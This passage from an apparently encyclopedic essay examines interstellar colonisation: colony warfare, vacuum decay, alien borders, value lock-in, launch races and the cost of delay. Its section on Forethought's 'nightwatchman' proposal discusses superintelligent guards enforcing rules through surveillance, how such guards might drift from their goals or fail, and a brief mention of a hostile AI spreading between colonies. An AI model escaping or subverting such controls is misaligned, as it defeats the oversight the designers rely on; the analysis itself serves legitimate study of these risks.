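A weaker laser would strengthen the defenders' position. Nearby rivals are a bigger problem for lock-in, because most colonies would have one within a few light-years, where attackers have much better information and defenders much less time. Millidge guesses that one swarm could deflect hundreds or thousands of projectiles per second. At 1,000 per second, it could stop about 30 billion in a year. If each projectile weighed a kilogram and travelled at 0.99*c*, a rival swarm ten light-years away could launch over 100,000 times as many in that year. Unless the defences were far better than Millidge assumes, the bombardment would destroy everything on a predictable orbit.

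Defenders might survive an attack and still lose their territory. The defenders Millidge describes survive partly by treating whatever they leave around their stars as expendable. Their values would survive the bombardment, but another civilisation might take the damaged systems if the survivors could not return in force. Colonies that wanted to hold territory would have to defend what they had around their stars, which is easiest to hit.

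### Would colonies have a reason to fight?

Torres predicts war between colonies, drawing on Hobbes's three causes of violence. The Philosophical Disquisitions post *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) lists these as competition for resources, fear of attack, and the wish for a fearsome reputation. Torres thinks no government could restrain these motives in colonies that had evolved into different species, could barely communicate, and had weapons too powerful for deterrence to work. Torres also sees no guarantee that colonies would have trade or democracy, which may help keep the peace on Earth.

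The blog's author replies that isolation removes many reasons to fight, since colonies 200 light-years apart that share no resources have little to quarrel about. *Space settlement and the time of perils* similarly argues that Bolivia and Bhutan do not go to war because they hardly deal with each other. The blog's author also thinks Torres's premises show only that nobody can rule out a catastrophic war, not that one is likely.

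The astrophysicist Milan Ćirković argues in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that aggression comes from biological evolution, so minds that people design or copy need not inherit it. He adds that plunder would not be worthwhile, since defenders could wreck their planets and asteroids before losing them, and billions of stars would remain unclaimed even if colonists had taken 99 per cent of those in the galaxy. A fanatical movement could spread its ideas by radio using fewer resources than it would need to send an army.

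Ćirković also dismisses the idea of weapons that could destroy a galaxy. Tearing the stars of the Milky Way away from one another would take tens of millions of years and about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, as much as converting more than 3,000 Suns entirely into energy would release. But an attacker would not have to separate the stars, and blowing up an Earth-sized planet at every one of them would take about a ten-millionth of that energy.

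His point about free stars is convincing while plenty remain, but self-copying probes could take them all within a few million years. He suggests that colonists could then look for undefended stars in nearby galaxies, where other probes might have arrived first. Designed minds may also be less peaceful than he expects. Hanson's model of the colonisation race requires only that colonists vary and pass on their goals, whether or not they are biological.

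Neither reply accounts well for attacks motivated by fear. Even if two neighbouring colonies wanted nothing from each other, either might strike first if it thought the other could destroy it with 37 days' warning. Hidden reserves would make such a strike less tempting, because the victim could retaliate. How often colonies fought would therefore depend partly on whether they had prepared for war before they had any enemies.

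### Disasters that no defence can stop

A disaster such as vacuum decay could destroy even colonies that no army could conquer. Physicists do not know whether empty space is in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, a sufficiently violent event might tip a small region into a lower one. The change would spread as a bubble at almost the speed of light, too fast for anyone to see it coming. It would alter the laws of physics inside the bubble and destroy everything it reached.

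Jordan Stone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argues that expansion makes disasters of this kind more likely. Its sequel, *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (Stone, 2026), lists vacuum decay, contagious and destructive ideas, hostile self-replicating spacecraft and faster-than-light travel as the most worrying cases. Stone puts the chance that such disasters are possible and could destroy a galactic civilisation at 20 to 70 per cent, "depending on the day".

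Spreading out normally makes a civilisation safer, since an asteroid that destroys one colony spares the rest. Stone quotes Ord's explanation of why this protection fails when one colony can destroy all the others. With 100 billion settled systems, each century would carry as much risk as 100 billion centuries in a single system. If each system had a one-in-a-trillion chance per century of triggering vacuum decay, the chance that at least one did so would be about 10 per cent per century, although the resulting bubble might take up to 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

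Ćirković objects that vacuum instability is pure speculation and that nobody should plan around it. Stone agrees that the physics is unsettled. When a reader suggested that distributed backups could repair any local damage, Stone replied that nearly all the disasters on the list either spread by themselves or have unlimited range.

Threats that spread as information may be easier to stop. Ord writes in *The Precipice* that a hostile AI would probably affect all planets if it affected one. *Space settlement and the time of perils* answers that a signal can do harm only if somebody receives it, so colonies that refused all contact might escape. A commenter points out that such an AI could send killer probes instead. Those probes would have to get past the colony's defences, so it would still matter whether defenders have the advantage over attackers.

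Distance is the only protection against vacuum decay, and it works only where the universe's expansion permanently keeps the bubble away. Two galaxies six billion light-years apart, for example, will lose contact in about 17 billion years, and a bubble that starts in one after that will never reach the other. Stone considers accelerating star systems away from one another, but objects that this would use up resources that people could use to live well. Expansion will separate colonies in different groups of galaxies without using those resources, provided that dark energy doesn't fade so much that the event horizon disappears. Expansion will never separate colonies within the Local Group.

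Stone's other remedies are to limit each colony's power, to make all colonies behave alike, or to have fewer independent colonies. Giving every colony the same AI might prevent reckless experiments, but if that AI made a mistake, every colony might make it. Stone also suggests that civilisations may come to agree on moral questions as they advance. They would only have to agree that nobody should run experiments that might destroy the galaxy.

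### Borders with alien civilisations

Even if all human colonies lived in peace, other civilisations might be expanding towards them. Hanson, Martin, McCarter and Paulson (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, estimate when humans and such a civilisation would meet. They assume that advanced life must pass several very unlikely evolutionary steps, so it appears increasingly often as the universe ages. They also assume that some civilisations then expand at a steady speed and prevent new ones from arising in their territory.

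Humanity seems to have appeared early, because small stars will shine for trillions of years and might support life for much of that time. The model's explanation is that expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe, after which no new ones can arise. Astronomers see none of them, in this model, because they expand so fast that they arrive soon after their light. On these assumptions, human descendants who also expanded would meet aliens in roughly 200 million to two billion years. If small stars cannot support advanced life, however, humanity is not especially early, and the model loses much of its support.

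Aliens could limit an expansion long before the event horizon did. Using Ord's figure for the density of galaxies, a front that moved at 0.8*c* and met another after a billion years would have reached about two million galaxies, instead of the 8.7 billion it could otherwise reach. Even if the colonies copied their founders' values faithfully, they would lock in those values only on their own side of the border.

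If star systems are easier to defend than to attack, the border between two civilisations would probably stay close to where their fronts met. Ćirković notes that a large technological gap could overcome the defender's advantage, and that such a gap is more likely with aliens than between human colonies. Two civilisations that had both reached technological maturity would have no such gap, even if one was 100 million years older. The newest colonies at the front would be the most exposed, because they would have had little time to build defences.

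### How fast could later events erase today's influence?

Conquest, disaster and aliens could each cancel whatever the founders achieved. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, models their combined effect. Suppose that someone today makes a good state of the world slightly more likely, such as the survival of civilisation. The difference lasts until an outside event makes the earlier choice irrelevant. A war that destroys civilisation has this effect, and so does the arrival of aliens who would have filled the region even if humanity had died out. (MacAskill puts the chance that aliens would eventually do so at around 50 per cent, if all life on Earth disappeared.)

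If such events happen at an average rate of *r* per year, the chance that none has happened after *t* years is e<sup>−*rt*</sup>. Meanwhile the number of stars inside the expanding bubble of colonies grows roughly with *t*³. Leaving out constants, the expected value of the original choice is

∫ *t*³ e<sup>−*rt*</sup> *dt*, from *t* = 0 to *t* = ∞.

Substituting *x* = *rt* turns this into (1/*r*⁴) ∫ *x*³ e<sup>−*x*</sup> *dx*. The remaining integral is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, so the answer is 6/*r*⁴. Halving *r* makes the future 16 times as valuable, and cutting it to a tenth makes it 10,000 times as valuable. For a civilisation that never left the Solar System and stayed the same size, the integral would be 1/*r*, and cutting the risk to a tenth would make the future ten times as valuable.

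Tarsney's full model also allows for the value of life on Earth and for the scarcity of stars outside the Milky Way. He compares spending a million dollars on preventing human extinction with spending it on health programmes that would provide 10,000 years of healthy life. He deliberately makes cautious assumptions, including settlement at 0.1*c* and only 300 million people per star.

| Erasing events per year (*r*) | Value of preventing extinction, relative to health programmes | Time by which 99 per cent of the value has arrived |
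|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 10,000 years |
| 1 in 7,400 | 1 | 74,000 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 1 million years |
| 1 in a million | 47 million | 5.6 million years |
| 1 in a billion | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 10 billion years |

The gain when *r* falls from one in 100,000 to one in a million is less than 10,000-fold because the settlers run out of stars in the Milky Way. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Tarsney is fairly confident that *r* is below one in 100 and cannot rule out values below one in 10²⁰. This uncertainty favours the long term, because even a small chance of a tiny *r* dominates the average. A 1 per cent chance that *r* is one in a million is worth about 470,000 times as much as the health programmes, even if the money achieves nothing in the other 99 per cent of cases. Tarsney worries that this reasoning makes decisions depend entirely on tiny probabilities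 of enormous benefits.

The same mathematics applies to a founder's values, with *r* as the rate at which conquest, persuasion or disaster wipes out the difference the founder made. Defence-dominance would lower *r* by making conquest rare, and could matter more than much faster expansion. Doubling the speed of the front multiplies the number of stars at any time by eight, while halving *r* multiplies the total value by 16.

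Tarsney treats *r* as constant, but Ord's argument implies that it would rise with the number of colonies. If each colony has a chance *q* per year of destroying all the others, the chance that no disaster has happened after *X* colony-years (one colony surviving for one year is one colony-year) is e<sup>−*qX*</sup>. Adding this up over all values of *X* gives an expected total of 1/*q* colony-years, however fast the civilisation expands. If *q* is one in 10¹⁸, the total is 10¹⁸ colony-years, enough for 100 billion colonies to last ten million years or for a million colonies to last a trillion years.

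As long as one disaster could reach every colony, faster expansion would then make the end come sooner without increasing the expected total of colony-years. Once groups of galaxies had moved out of one another's reach, each surviving group could expect another 1/*q* colony-years, if its stars lasted that long.

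## Could lasting rules be built into the probes before launch?

The threat of punishment from home is unlikely to deter a colony from doing something disastrous, because the punishment would arrive decades or millennia after the offence. A home civilisation that wants its colonies to obey a rule therefore has to send the means of enforcing it with the probes. This could be a simple counter that stops a replicator after a set number of copies, or a superintelligent guard with power over a whole star system.

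### The nightwatchman proposal

In August 2026, Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* argued for sending a guard with each probe. The guard would be an artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and it would enforce the same rules in every settled star system. The title refers to the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government that only protects people from attack and upholds property and contracts. Forethought took the idea from a brief mention in a supplement to *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

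The code would cover three kinds of harm that a single colony could cause even if its neighbours had excellent defences:

- Colonists might race to claim empty stars and burn much of the energy they found to launch more and faster probes. Forethought is unsure how much they could waste in this way.
- A colony might destroy everything within reach, for example by triggering vacuum decay. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that a technologically mature civilisation could do this deliberately.
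- A cruel or misguided colony might create far more suffering than factory farming does now. If its star system was easy to defend, outsiders could not intervene.

The plan has six parts.

1. Before any launch, people take time to decide on the guard's design and code. They may wait until technology is nearly mature, when they will know better which dangers the guard must prevent.
2. Every probe that leaves the Solar System carries a nightwatchman. At the destination it keeps a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to defeat anyone else there.
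3. To keep that advantage, it may have to monitor the growth of industry and the creation of other superintelligences. Each new one must either share its aims or be too weak to interfere.
4. It lets a probe leave only if the probe carries another nightwatchman and obeys any rules against racing.
5. It, or a delegate it trusts, inspects how the inhabitants use computers and other resources, and stops whatever the code forbids.
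6. It changes its policies when legitimate authorities instruct it to.

In all other matters, the inhabitants would govern themselves as they wished.

The nightwatchman could also enforce contracts between colonies. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth agrees to make hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy agrees to run digital copies of Earl in return. From a distance, Earl cannot tell whether Andy's computers are running copies of him or more hedonium. If Andy cheats, Earl may go on making hedonium for two million years before he finds out. A nightwatchman at each end could check that both sides kept the agreement. Forethought suggests more tentatively that nightwatchmen might collect taxes to fund shared projects such as scientific research and defence against aliens.

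Carrying the guard would hardly slow a probe, because stored data weighs so little. It is harder to decide when probes must start carrying one. Forethought accepts that very slow probes, or probes that cannot copy themselves, could leave without a guard. But the first probe that could win a race for territory, or found a colony that could trigger a galactic disaster, must carry one, because a guard sent later might be outrun or overpowered. Nobody knows yet how capable a probe would have to be to do either.

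### Would the guard stay loyal, and could people live with it?

Forethought wants the nightwatchmen to enforce the code with 100 per cent reliability, meaning that the expected number of failures across all colonies and the whole future should be well below one. It concedes that nobody can build such a system today, but hopes that backups, error correction and formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) may eventually make it possible. MacAskill's essay for Forethought also suggests restarting a stored copy of the original AI now and then to test whether the working enforcers still hold its goals.

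These methods protect the code better than its interpretation. An engineer could prove that a nightwatchman will block every launch without a guard, because "launch" and "guard" can have exact definitions. But to enforce a ban on astronomical suffering, the nightwatchman must identify which computer programs can suffer. A proof that the software meets its specification does not help if the specification is wrong about that.

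The nightwatchman would also have to watch people closely. Forethought thinks it might need to monitor every large industrial facility in each star system, and accepts that this conflicts with some ideas of freedom and privacy. Even that might not be enough, because in less than three trillionths of a second, a Dyson swarm like the one Armstrong and Sandberg describe delivers the energy to launch a 0.4 kg probe at 0.1*c*. While empty stars remained nearby, the nightwatchman would have to detect diversions of energy that small. A stray slow probe would matter much less once every star had an owner.

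Forethought replies that the strictness of surveillance could vary with the danger. A few people evading taxes would do little harm, but surveillance must catch every attempt to trigger vacuum decay. Forethought would not trust any present government with such powers, because a system built to find terrorists can also find dissidents. It expects that engineers will probably learn to build AI systems that provably enforce only a narrow code, and says it would probably oppose its own proposal if they could not.

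Another suggestion is that the nightwatchmen should switch themselves off once all reachable stars have owners, ideally after the expansion of the universe has carried galaxy groups out of contact with each other. Most people might then live after the surveillance ended, in what Ord calls the era of isolation. Forethought admits that nothing would then prevent a colony from causing suffering. Colonies within the same group would never lose contact, so vacuum decay in the Milky Way could still destroy Andromeda.

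### Police probes

Armstrong and Sandberg's police probes would reach every destination before anybody else and keep unauthorised settlers out, rather than supervise settlers as a nightwatchman does. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that, with good enough backups, these probes could stay in place unobtrusively and indefinitely. They add that an early alien civilisation might already have placed such probes around us, with instructions to stop anyone else from building rivals.

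An uninhabited system is easier to police than an inhabited one, because nobody there is trying to outwit the police probe. If the probe breaks down, the failure does harm only if fugitives happen to arrive. But police probes have to copy themselves to cover so many stars, and a faulty one could start the expansion it was sent to prevent.

### Limits on copying

In *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, Ellery (2022) took the idea of a copy limit from living cells. Telomeres, the caps on the ends of DNA strands, get shorter each time a cell divides. They act as a counter, and a typical human cell stops dividing after about 50 rounds, known as the Hayflick limit. A replicator could have a counter that falls by one with each generation and blocks further copying at zero.

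A counter that limits the number of probe generations would confine probes to a region around home. If each hop covered ten light-years, a counter set at 38 would stop them 380 light-years out, in a region of about 930,000 stars. Crossing the whole galaxy would require a counter set at 10,000, which would hardly restrict probes within the galaxy. If each colony launched very many probes, three generations would be enough to reach every star, so the designers would also have to limit the number and range of each colony's probes.

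Ellery found that counting mechanisms are vulnerable to "cancerous runaway", in which a cell that has lost its limit keeps dividing while its neighbours stop. A probe that lost its limit would likewise keep copying itself after the others stopped, and would face no competition for the rest of the galaxy. If each of the 930,000 colonies had a one-in-a-million chance of losing its counter, there would be a 60 per cent chance of at least one losing it. Keeping many copies of the counter would make accidental loss very rare, but colonists with a universal constructor could still deliberately build a probe without one.

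A shortage of parts is harder to bypass than a software counter that limits replication. A home civilisation could keep its probes dependent on imported chips, as in Borgue and Hein's design, but colonists might learn to make the chips themselves.

### Expiry dates and instructions to wait

The permission to copy could also expire unless the home civilisation renewed it by radio. A lost message would be less dangerous under this scheme than with a recall order, because probes that missed a renewal would stop copying, while probes that missed a recall would carry on. But the whole expansion would halt if the home civilisation collapsed. Withholding renewals would also be a poor way to punish bad behaviour, since a colony 50,000 light-years away would go on receiving them for 100,000 years after it broke the rules.

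Alternatively, the probes could settle a system but wait for a message from home before doing anything important there. They could receive the message with radio telescopes like those in MacAskill's essay. Because radio signals travel faster than any probe, the home civilisation could launch the probes before deciding what they should do. If it sent a probe to Andromeda at 0.99*c*, it could deliberate for 25,000 years after launch and its message would still arrive no later than the probe.

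A probe that waits for instructions can claim a star system before anyone decides what to do with it. But this leaves the decision to whoever controls the transmitter in 25,000 years' time, who may be a tyrant. Designers would also need to decide in advance what the probe should do if no message came. Waiting for ever would leave the star system unused, but if the probe eventually acted on its own, say after a million years, its original goals would still matter. A waiting colony also needs enough industry and weapons to keep rivals out, so it must be trustworthy before it receives its orders.

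### The single-failure problem

In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson points out that a government trying to restrain expansion must succeed everywhere, because one group of descendants that escapes control and keeps expanding can undo all the successes elsewhere. He argues that the problem gets worse with more colonies, greater distances and better technology.

Suppose that each of *N* colonies has an independent chance *q* of ever breaking the rule. The chance that all of them comply is

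(1 − *q*)<sup>*N*</sup>, or approximately e<sup>−*Nq*</sup> when *q* is small.

For ten million colonies and a one-in-a-million chance each, *Nq* is 10, and the chance of full compliance is about 0.005 per cent.

| Chance that a colony ever breaks the rule | All of 1,000 colonies comply | All of 10 million comply | All of 250 billion comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 0.005% | practically zero |
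| 1 in a billion | 99.9999% | 99.0% | practically zero |
| 1 in a trillion | almost 100% | 99.999% | 78% |
| 1 in 100 trillion | almost 100% | almost 100% | 99.75% |

The last column covers only the Milky Way, and the chances shown are over a colony's whole life. For a 99 per cent chance that 250 billion colonies all complied for a billion years, they could average no more than about one breach per 25 billion trillion years of colony life. Engineers might achieve that rate for stored data, but they have no comparable method for making a mind's judgement more reliable.

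The odds change if failures are correlated. Suppose that every colony has an identical nightwatchman, that the design has a 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw, and that nothing else can go wrong. There is then a 99 per cent chance that no colony ever breaks the rule, however many there are, and a 1 per cent chance that every nightwatchman fails. Forethought calls this a single point of vulnerability and considers using several designs to reduce it. With ten independent designs, each guarding a tenth of the colonies and carrying the same 1 per cent risk, they would almost certainly not all fail, but the chance that at least one did would rise to 9.6 per cent.

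The better arrangement depends on the harm. If one rogue colony can trigger vacuum decay, ten designs make disaster nearly ten times as likely. If each rogue colony harms only its own inhabitants, the expected number of victims is the same either way, and several designs remove the risk of losing everything at once. Putting two different guards in every system would not fully solve the problem, even though the chance of both failing would be only one in 10,000. Two guards cannot both have enough power to defeat everyone else, and a flawed guard might attack a sound one.

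Neighbouring colonies can also make a single failure less serious. If each of ten million colonies has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the rule, about ten will break it. If neighbours contain 99.9 per cent of violators, the chance that none escapes rises from 0.005 per cent to 99 per cent. Neighbours can contain a violator by holding their own stars, without conquering it. A violator at the colonisation front, or one able to send probes to unsettled galaxies, is harder to contain.

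Containment does not help people who suffer inside a well-defended colony, but a rule against such suffering can still do good even if it sometimes fails. A ban on torture that failed in one star system in a million would leave 250,000 systems in the Milky Way where people could be tortured, but it would protect everyone else. Perfect compliance is necessary only for preventing vacuum decay and similar disasters, and better defences cannot reduce that requirement.

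### Locking in rules or locking in values

Forethought acknowledges that a guard nobody can overthrow is a form of lock-in. The nightwatchman would lock in a law but leave most values open. People could still found monasteries, markets or societies devoted to art. They could even want to conquer the galaxy, but the nightwatchman would prevent them from trying.

Forethought contrasts its proposal with two more drastic plans, one to fill the universe with hedonium and the other to give a wise AI control over every important decision in each system. It thinks its proposal may be close to the minimum lock-in needed to prevent catastrophe.

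Fixing only a few rules gives the founders fewer chances to make a permanent mistake. If they have a 90 per cent chance of getting each decision right, and the decisions are independent, they have a 73 per cent chance of getting all three rules right in a short code, but only a 0.5 per cent chance of getting all 50 values right in a fuller set. This is a reason to keep the code short, although mistakes differ in seriousness and a single bad rule could do more damage than many slightly wrong values.

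Even a short code can decide a great deal. A ban on vacuum decay would prevent almost nothing that anyone wants to do, but a rule that colonists must respect property is much more contentious because it protects whatever division of the stars exists when it takes effect. The forum post *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects to this part of the scenario from which Forethought took its idea. In that scenario, the distribution of wealth before AGI carries over into permanent rights to cosmic resources. Some people buy other people's galaxies, and a permanent underclass remains, although its members are rich by 2026 standards. An unchallengeable guard would make any such division very hard to reverse. Taxes could soften it, but only if the code allowed them from the start or people could add them later.

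If people can amend the code, they may also add to it. MacAskill describes how a government that is secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40, until its power is permanent. He warns that a world that at first agreed only on minimal moral norms could slide towards much fuller lock-in in the same way. With nightwatchmen already in every star system, whoever controlled the amendments could bring about that lock-in without winning a war. A code that nobody could amend would avoid this danger but preserve every mistake in the original.

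### Amending a rule across light-years

Some updates need much less trust than others. If scientists discover a new way to destroy the universe, they can send the nightwatchmen their reasoning, and each can check it without trusting the sender. The message would have to be secret, or every colony would learn how to destroy the universe. Forethought doubts that such updates will be necessary, because it expects scientists in the Solar System to discover most of these dangers before expansion begins.

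Changing what the code forbids requires authority as well as information. Forethought imagines a vote of everyone, but does not settle who should get a vote. If each mind had one, colonies could gain votes by copying digital citizens before an election. Giving each star system a vote would favour the colonies that had expanded fastest.

A vote would also be slow. A proposal sent from the centre of the Milky Way would take about 50,000 years to reach the rim, the ballots another 50,000 to return, and the result 50,000 more to go out. The amendment could name a starting date far enough ahead for every colony to adopt it at the same time, so that neighbours never lived under different codes.

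The nightwatchmen would also need protection against forged or stolen votes. Suppose they accept an amendment only if at least seven of ten distant star systems have signed it. If each system has an independent 10 per cent chance of falling under a usurper's control, the usurper has about a one-in-100,000 chance of capturing at least seven. But the same safeguard can block legitimate changes. If each system had a 30 per cent chance of having died out or stopped communicating, the chance that too few remained to approve anything would be 35 per cent. The founders could let the survivors appoint replacements, but a usurper who captured seven systems could then appoint the rest.

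The event horizon eventually makes a common vote across galaxies impossible. Twelve billion years from now, a signal's reach will have fallen to 8.1 billion light-years. Because a vote needs three signal journeys, it could then include only colonies within 2.7 billion light-years of where the ballots were counted. That is less than 1 per cent of the volume that probes at a steady 0.8*c* could settle. All the other colonies would have to keep the last version of the code they received, unless the original let them amend it themselves. The founders could let each group of galaxies amend the code once it had lost contact with all the others, because nothing it did could then harm them unless dark energy faded enough to bring them back into contact.

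## Who would launch first, and what would waiting cost?

A home civilisation needs time to write a careful code for its probes, and it has that time only if nobody else launches first. Whether it can reasonably wait depends on who else can launch, how much it trusts them and how much of the universe becomes unreachable in the meantime.

### Five motives for expansion

Armstrong and Sandberg give five reasons why somebody in an advanced civilisation would probably start an expansion:

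1. Some groups want to colonise for its own sake. Examples are utilitarians who hope to fill the universe with happy lives, space enthusiasts such as the British Interplanetary Society, and certain religious groups.
2. Some groups, whether criminal or oppressed, want to escape from a dominant power.
3. A dominant power may want to prevent both, and may send police probes everywhere to do it.
4. A civilisation may want to survive. A supernova or a burst of gamma rays could destroy one that has only a few stars, and a war could destroy one that has only a single galaxy.
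5. A civilisation may want to stop others from seizing resources that they could later use against it.

A single group with a single motive would be enough to start interstellar colonisation. With a thousandth of a Dyson swarm, it could launch Armstrong and Sandberg's whole fusion-powered fleet in about 250 days, compared with six hours for the full swarm. Armstrong and Sandberg expect the groups most eager to colonise to be among the most eager to take over new energy sources.

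Better relations between rivals would weaken the motives to escape, police and pre-empt, since these come from distrust of others, but the wishes to colonise and to survive would remain.

### A race that nobody wants

Two hypothetical powers, North and South, can both launch probes. Each would prefer that both wait and decide carefully what to do with the stars, but fears that the other will use the delay to take them all. The table gives North's payoffs on an arbitrary scale, and South's are the mirror image.

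| | South waits | South launches |
|---|---|---|
| North waits | 10 | 0 |
| North launches | 8 | 6 |

If North knows that South will wait, it should wait too, because 10 is better than 8. If it knows that South will launch, it should launch, because 6 is better than 0. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters catch a stag only if each trusts the others to stay at their posts. If *p* is the chance that South launches, North does better by launching when

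8(1 − *p*) + 6*p* > 10(1 − *p*), which means *p* > ¼.

North will therefore launch once it thinks there is more than a 25 per cent chance that South will. South can make the same calculation, and the more it thinks North fears a Southern launch, the more reason it has to launch first.

Armstrong and Sandberg describe an even less stable case. Their civilisations would all be content to see the universe left empty, but launching takes hardly any of their resources, and police probes could guard the stars while leaving them unused. Launching alone is then almost as good as mutual restraint. If launching alone is worth 9.9 instead of 8, North should launch as soon as *p* exceeds 1.6 per cent. Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that there is "no justifiable reason to hang back". Their conclusion assumes that police probes are safe. If the probes might malfunction and start settling, or if launching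 makes a hasty design permanent, launching alone is worth less and North can tolerate a higher *p* before launching.

More rivals make restraint harder. With ten rivals, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of launching, the chance that at least one launches is 18 per cent, and North should still wait. With twenty rivals, the chance rises to 33 per cent, and North should launch.

A greedier North might value having the stars to itself at 12. It would then do better by launching, whether or not South launched. If South felt the same, both would launch and get 6, although each would have got 10 if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust alone cannot solve it, because each side would launch even if it were sure the other would wait.

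### What would remove the pressure?

North could safely wait if it could overtake South's probes later. That would raise the table's payoff for being second from 0 towards 6. At 6, North would lose nothing by waiting if South launched, and would gain by waiting if South held back.

Faster probes launched later could realistically overtake slow ones. According to *The prospect of von neumann probes* (2022), an editorial introducing a journal issue on the subject, probes that rely on gravity assists would need 1,000 to 10,000 years per light-year, and more advanced ones would almost certainly overtake them within the next century. However, later probes could not overtake a fleet already travelling close to the speed of light.

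Against a fast fleet, North could keep its own probes ready and launch them as soon as it saw South launch. Within the galaxy, if two fleets travel at the same speed, the gap between their arrivals is the same as the gap between their launches. If North responds within a week, South's probes have only a week at each star before North's arrive, which is probably too short to build strong defences. South then gains little by going first, and both can wait. But if both powers are ready to launch at once, a false alarm might start the race, as it could start a nuclear war.

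An agreement can help in either game, but the prisoner's dilemma requires penalties as well as inspections. In the stag hunt, each side prefers to wait if the other waits, so inspections that keep *p* below 25 per cent are enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, the expected penalty for cheating must exceed the gain from launching alone. With the payoffs above, that gain is 2, so if inspectors would catch half of all cheats, the penalty must exceed 4. The most dangerous launches should also be the hardest to hide, because sending a fleet to hundreds of millions of galaxies takes a star's entire energy output for hours. One small, slow probe would be much easier to conceal, but also easier to overtake.

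Armstrong and Sandberg note that older civilisations can claim a much larger part of the universe than younger ones. Even a united humanity might therefore feel some pressure to hurry, since it cannot make a treaty with aliens it has not met.

### The cost of a year's delay

Every year of delay puts some galaxies permanently out of reach. The event horizon is at a comoving distance of 16.5 billion light-years, and at present that distance shrinks by one light-year a year. Because volume depends on the cube of the radius, the share of the reachable volume lost each year is about

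3 × 1 ÷ 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion.

Using Ord's estimate of 17.5 billion galaxies within the horizon, that is about three galaxies a year.

| Delay | Share of reachable volume lost | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 part in 5.5 billion | 3 |
| 1,000 years | 1 part in 5.5 million | 3,200 |
| 1 million years | 0.018% | 3.2 million |
| 100 million years | 1.8% | 315 million |
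| 1 billion years | 17% | 2.9 billion |

Slower probes can reach fewer galaxies, but each year of delay reduces that number by the same fraction at any steady speed. Delay also wastes the fuel that stars burn while nobody uses their light, although the Sun burns only about one part in 100 billion of its potential fuel in a year.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated how many potential human lives are lost by delaying space settlement. He assumed that the Virgo supercluster, the region of galaxies that includes the Local Group, contains about 10¹³ stars and that each could support ten billion people. Every second of delay in settling it would then mean the loss of about 10¹⁴ potential lives. He still concluded that safety should take priority over speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so he calculated that cutting the risk of extinction or a similar permanent disaster by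 one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

The slow loss of reachable galaxies supports the same conclusion, since a civilisation could wait about 55 million years and lose only 1 per cent of the reachable volume. The number of lives lost with each second of delay is enormous only because the future could contain so many lives, and this multiplies the value of making the future safer or better by the same amount.

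Aliens would increase the loss from waiting, but not by enough to justify a rush. In an example from Hanson and his colleagues' model of expanding civilisations, humanity's front moves at 0.8*c* and meets aliens on every side after a billion years. Each year of delay would move the border inwards by 0.4 light-years and shrink humanity's territory by about one part in 670 million. This is eight times the loss from the expansion of the universe, but even a million years of delay would lose only 0.15 per cent of the territory.

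The risk of dying out before leaving the Solar System is far more serious than the loss of reachable volume. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the risk of extinction from natural causes at about one in 10,000 per century, or one in a million per year. That is 5,500 times the fraction of reachable volume lost each year. But colonies around a few nearby stars would remove most of this danger, so the risk gives no reason to send probes to distant galaxies quickly.

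### Time to think, and who keeps the peace meanwhile

Ord uses these small losses to support what he calls the long reflection, in which a civilisation that had made itself safe would spend as long as it needed working out what kind of future was best before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill makes a similar case in *What We Owe the Future*. A thousand years of debate would reduce the reachable volume by one part in 5.5 million. If the debate had even a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a worthless future, its expected benefit would be more than five times this loss.

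The political risks of waiting could be far more serious than the loss of reachable galaxies. A pause would require someone to stop impatient groups from launching, and a government strong enough to do so might become a permanent tyranny. If the chance of this were 0.1 per cent per century, a 10,000-year pause would carry a 9.5 per cent risk of tyranny, while the expansion of the universe would shrink the reachable volume by only one part in 550,000.

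Waiting also does not guarantee wiser decisions. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend on new generations who do not fully share their parents' views. Once people can design their successors, they may build in the morals of the day, and a long debate might only repeat what its founders believed. He thinks a world dictator would be especially unlikely to reflect well, because nobody could force him to answer opposing arguments. A single ruler would end the race between North and South, but might also end the debate the pause was meant to protect.

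If rivals are likely enough to launch, launching first can be better than waiting. Suppose a thousand years of reflection would make the settled universe 10 per cent more valuable, so that each year adds about one part in 10,000. If a rival's launch would destroy half the value, another year of reflection is worth the risk only while the chance of such a launch is below one in 5,000 per year. Above that, a government that cannot reach a deal with its rivals should launch, even if it would prefer to keep reflecting.

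A government could postpone many decisions by sending probes that claimed star systems and waited for instructions. This would leave time for reflection, but it would also reward the government for taking the stars first. Rivals who did not trust its promise to share them later would have as much reason to race as before.

### The case for forbidding expansion

In their 1983 reply to Tipler, Sagan and Newman argued that a prudent civilisation would prevent anyone from building interstellar replicators, rather than just delay them, and would strictly limit the use of replicators at home. They thought advanced civilisations would also try to destroy any that others released. They feared runaway copying, which writers on nanotechnology call "grey goo". If a 500-ton replicator and its descendants doubled in number every 500 years, they would weigh as much as the asteroid belt after 52 doublings,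 or 26,000 years. Distance limits how fast replicators can spread between stars, but it would do little to slow them within a planetary system.

Ellery's objection that every civilisation would have to show the same restraint does not apply to advice for a single civilisation. Supporters of replicators propose built-in limits on copying to address the safety worry, although *The prospect of von neumann probes* concedes that engineers would need several layers of protection that nobody has yet explored.

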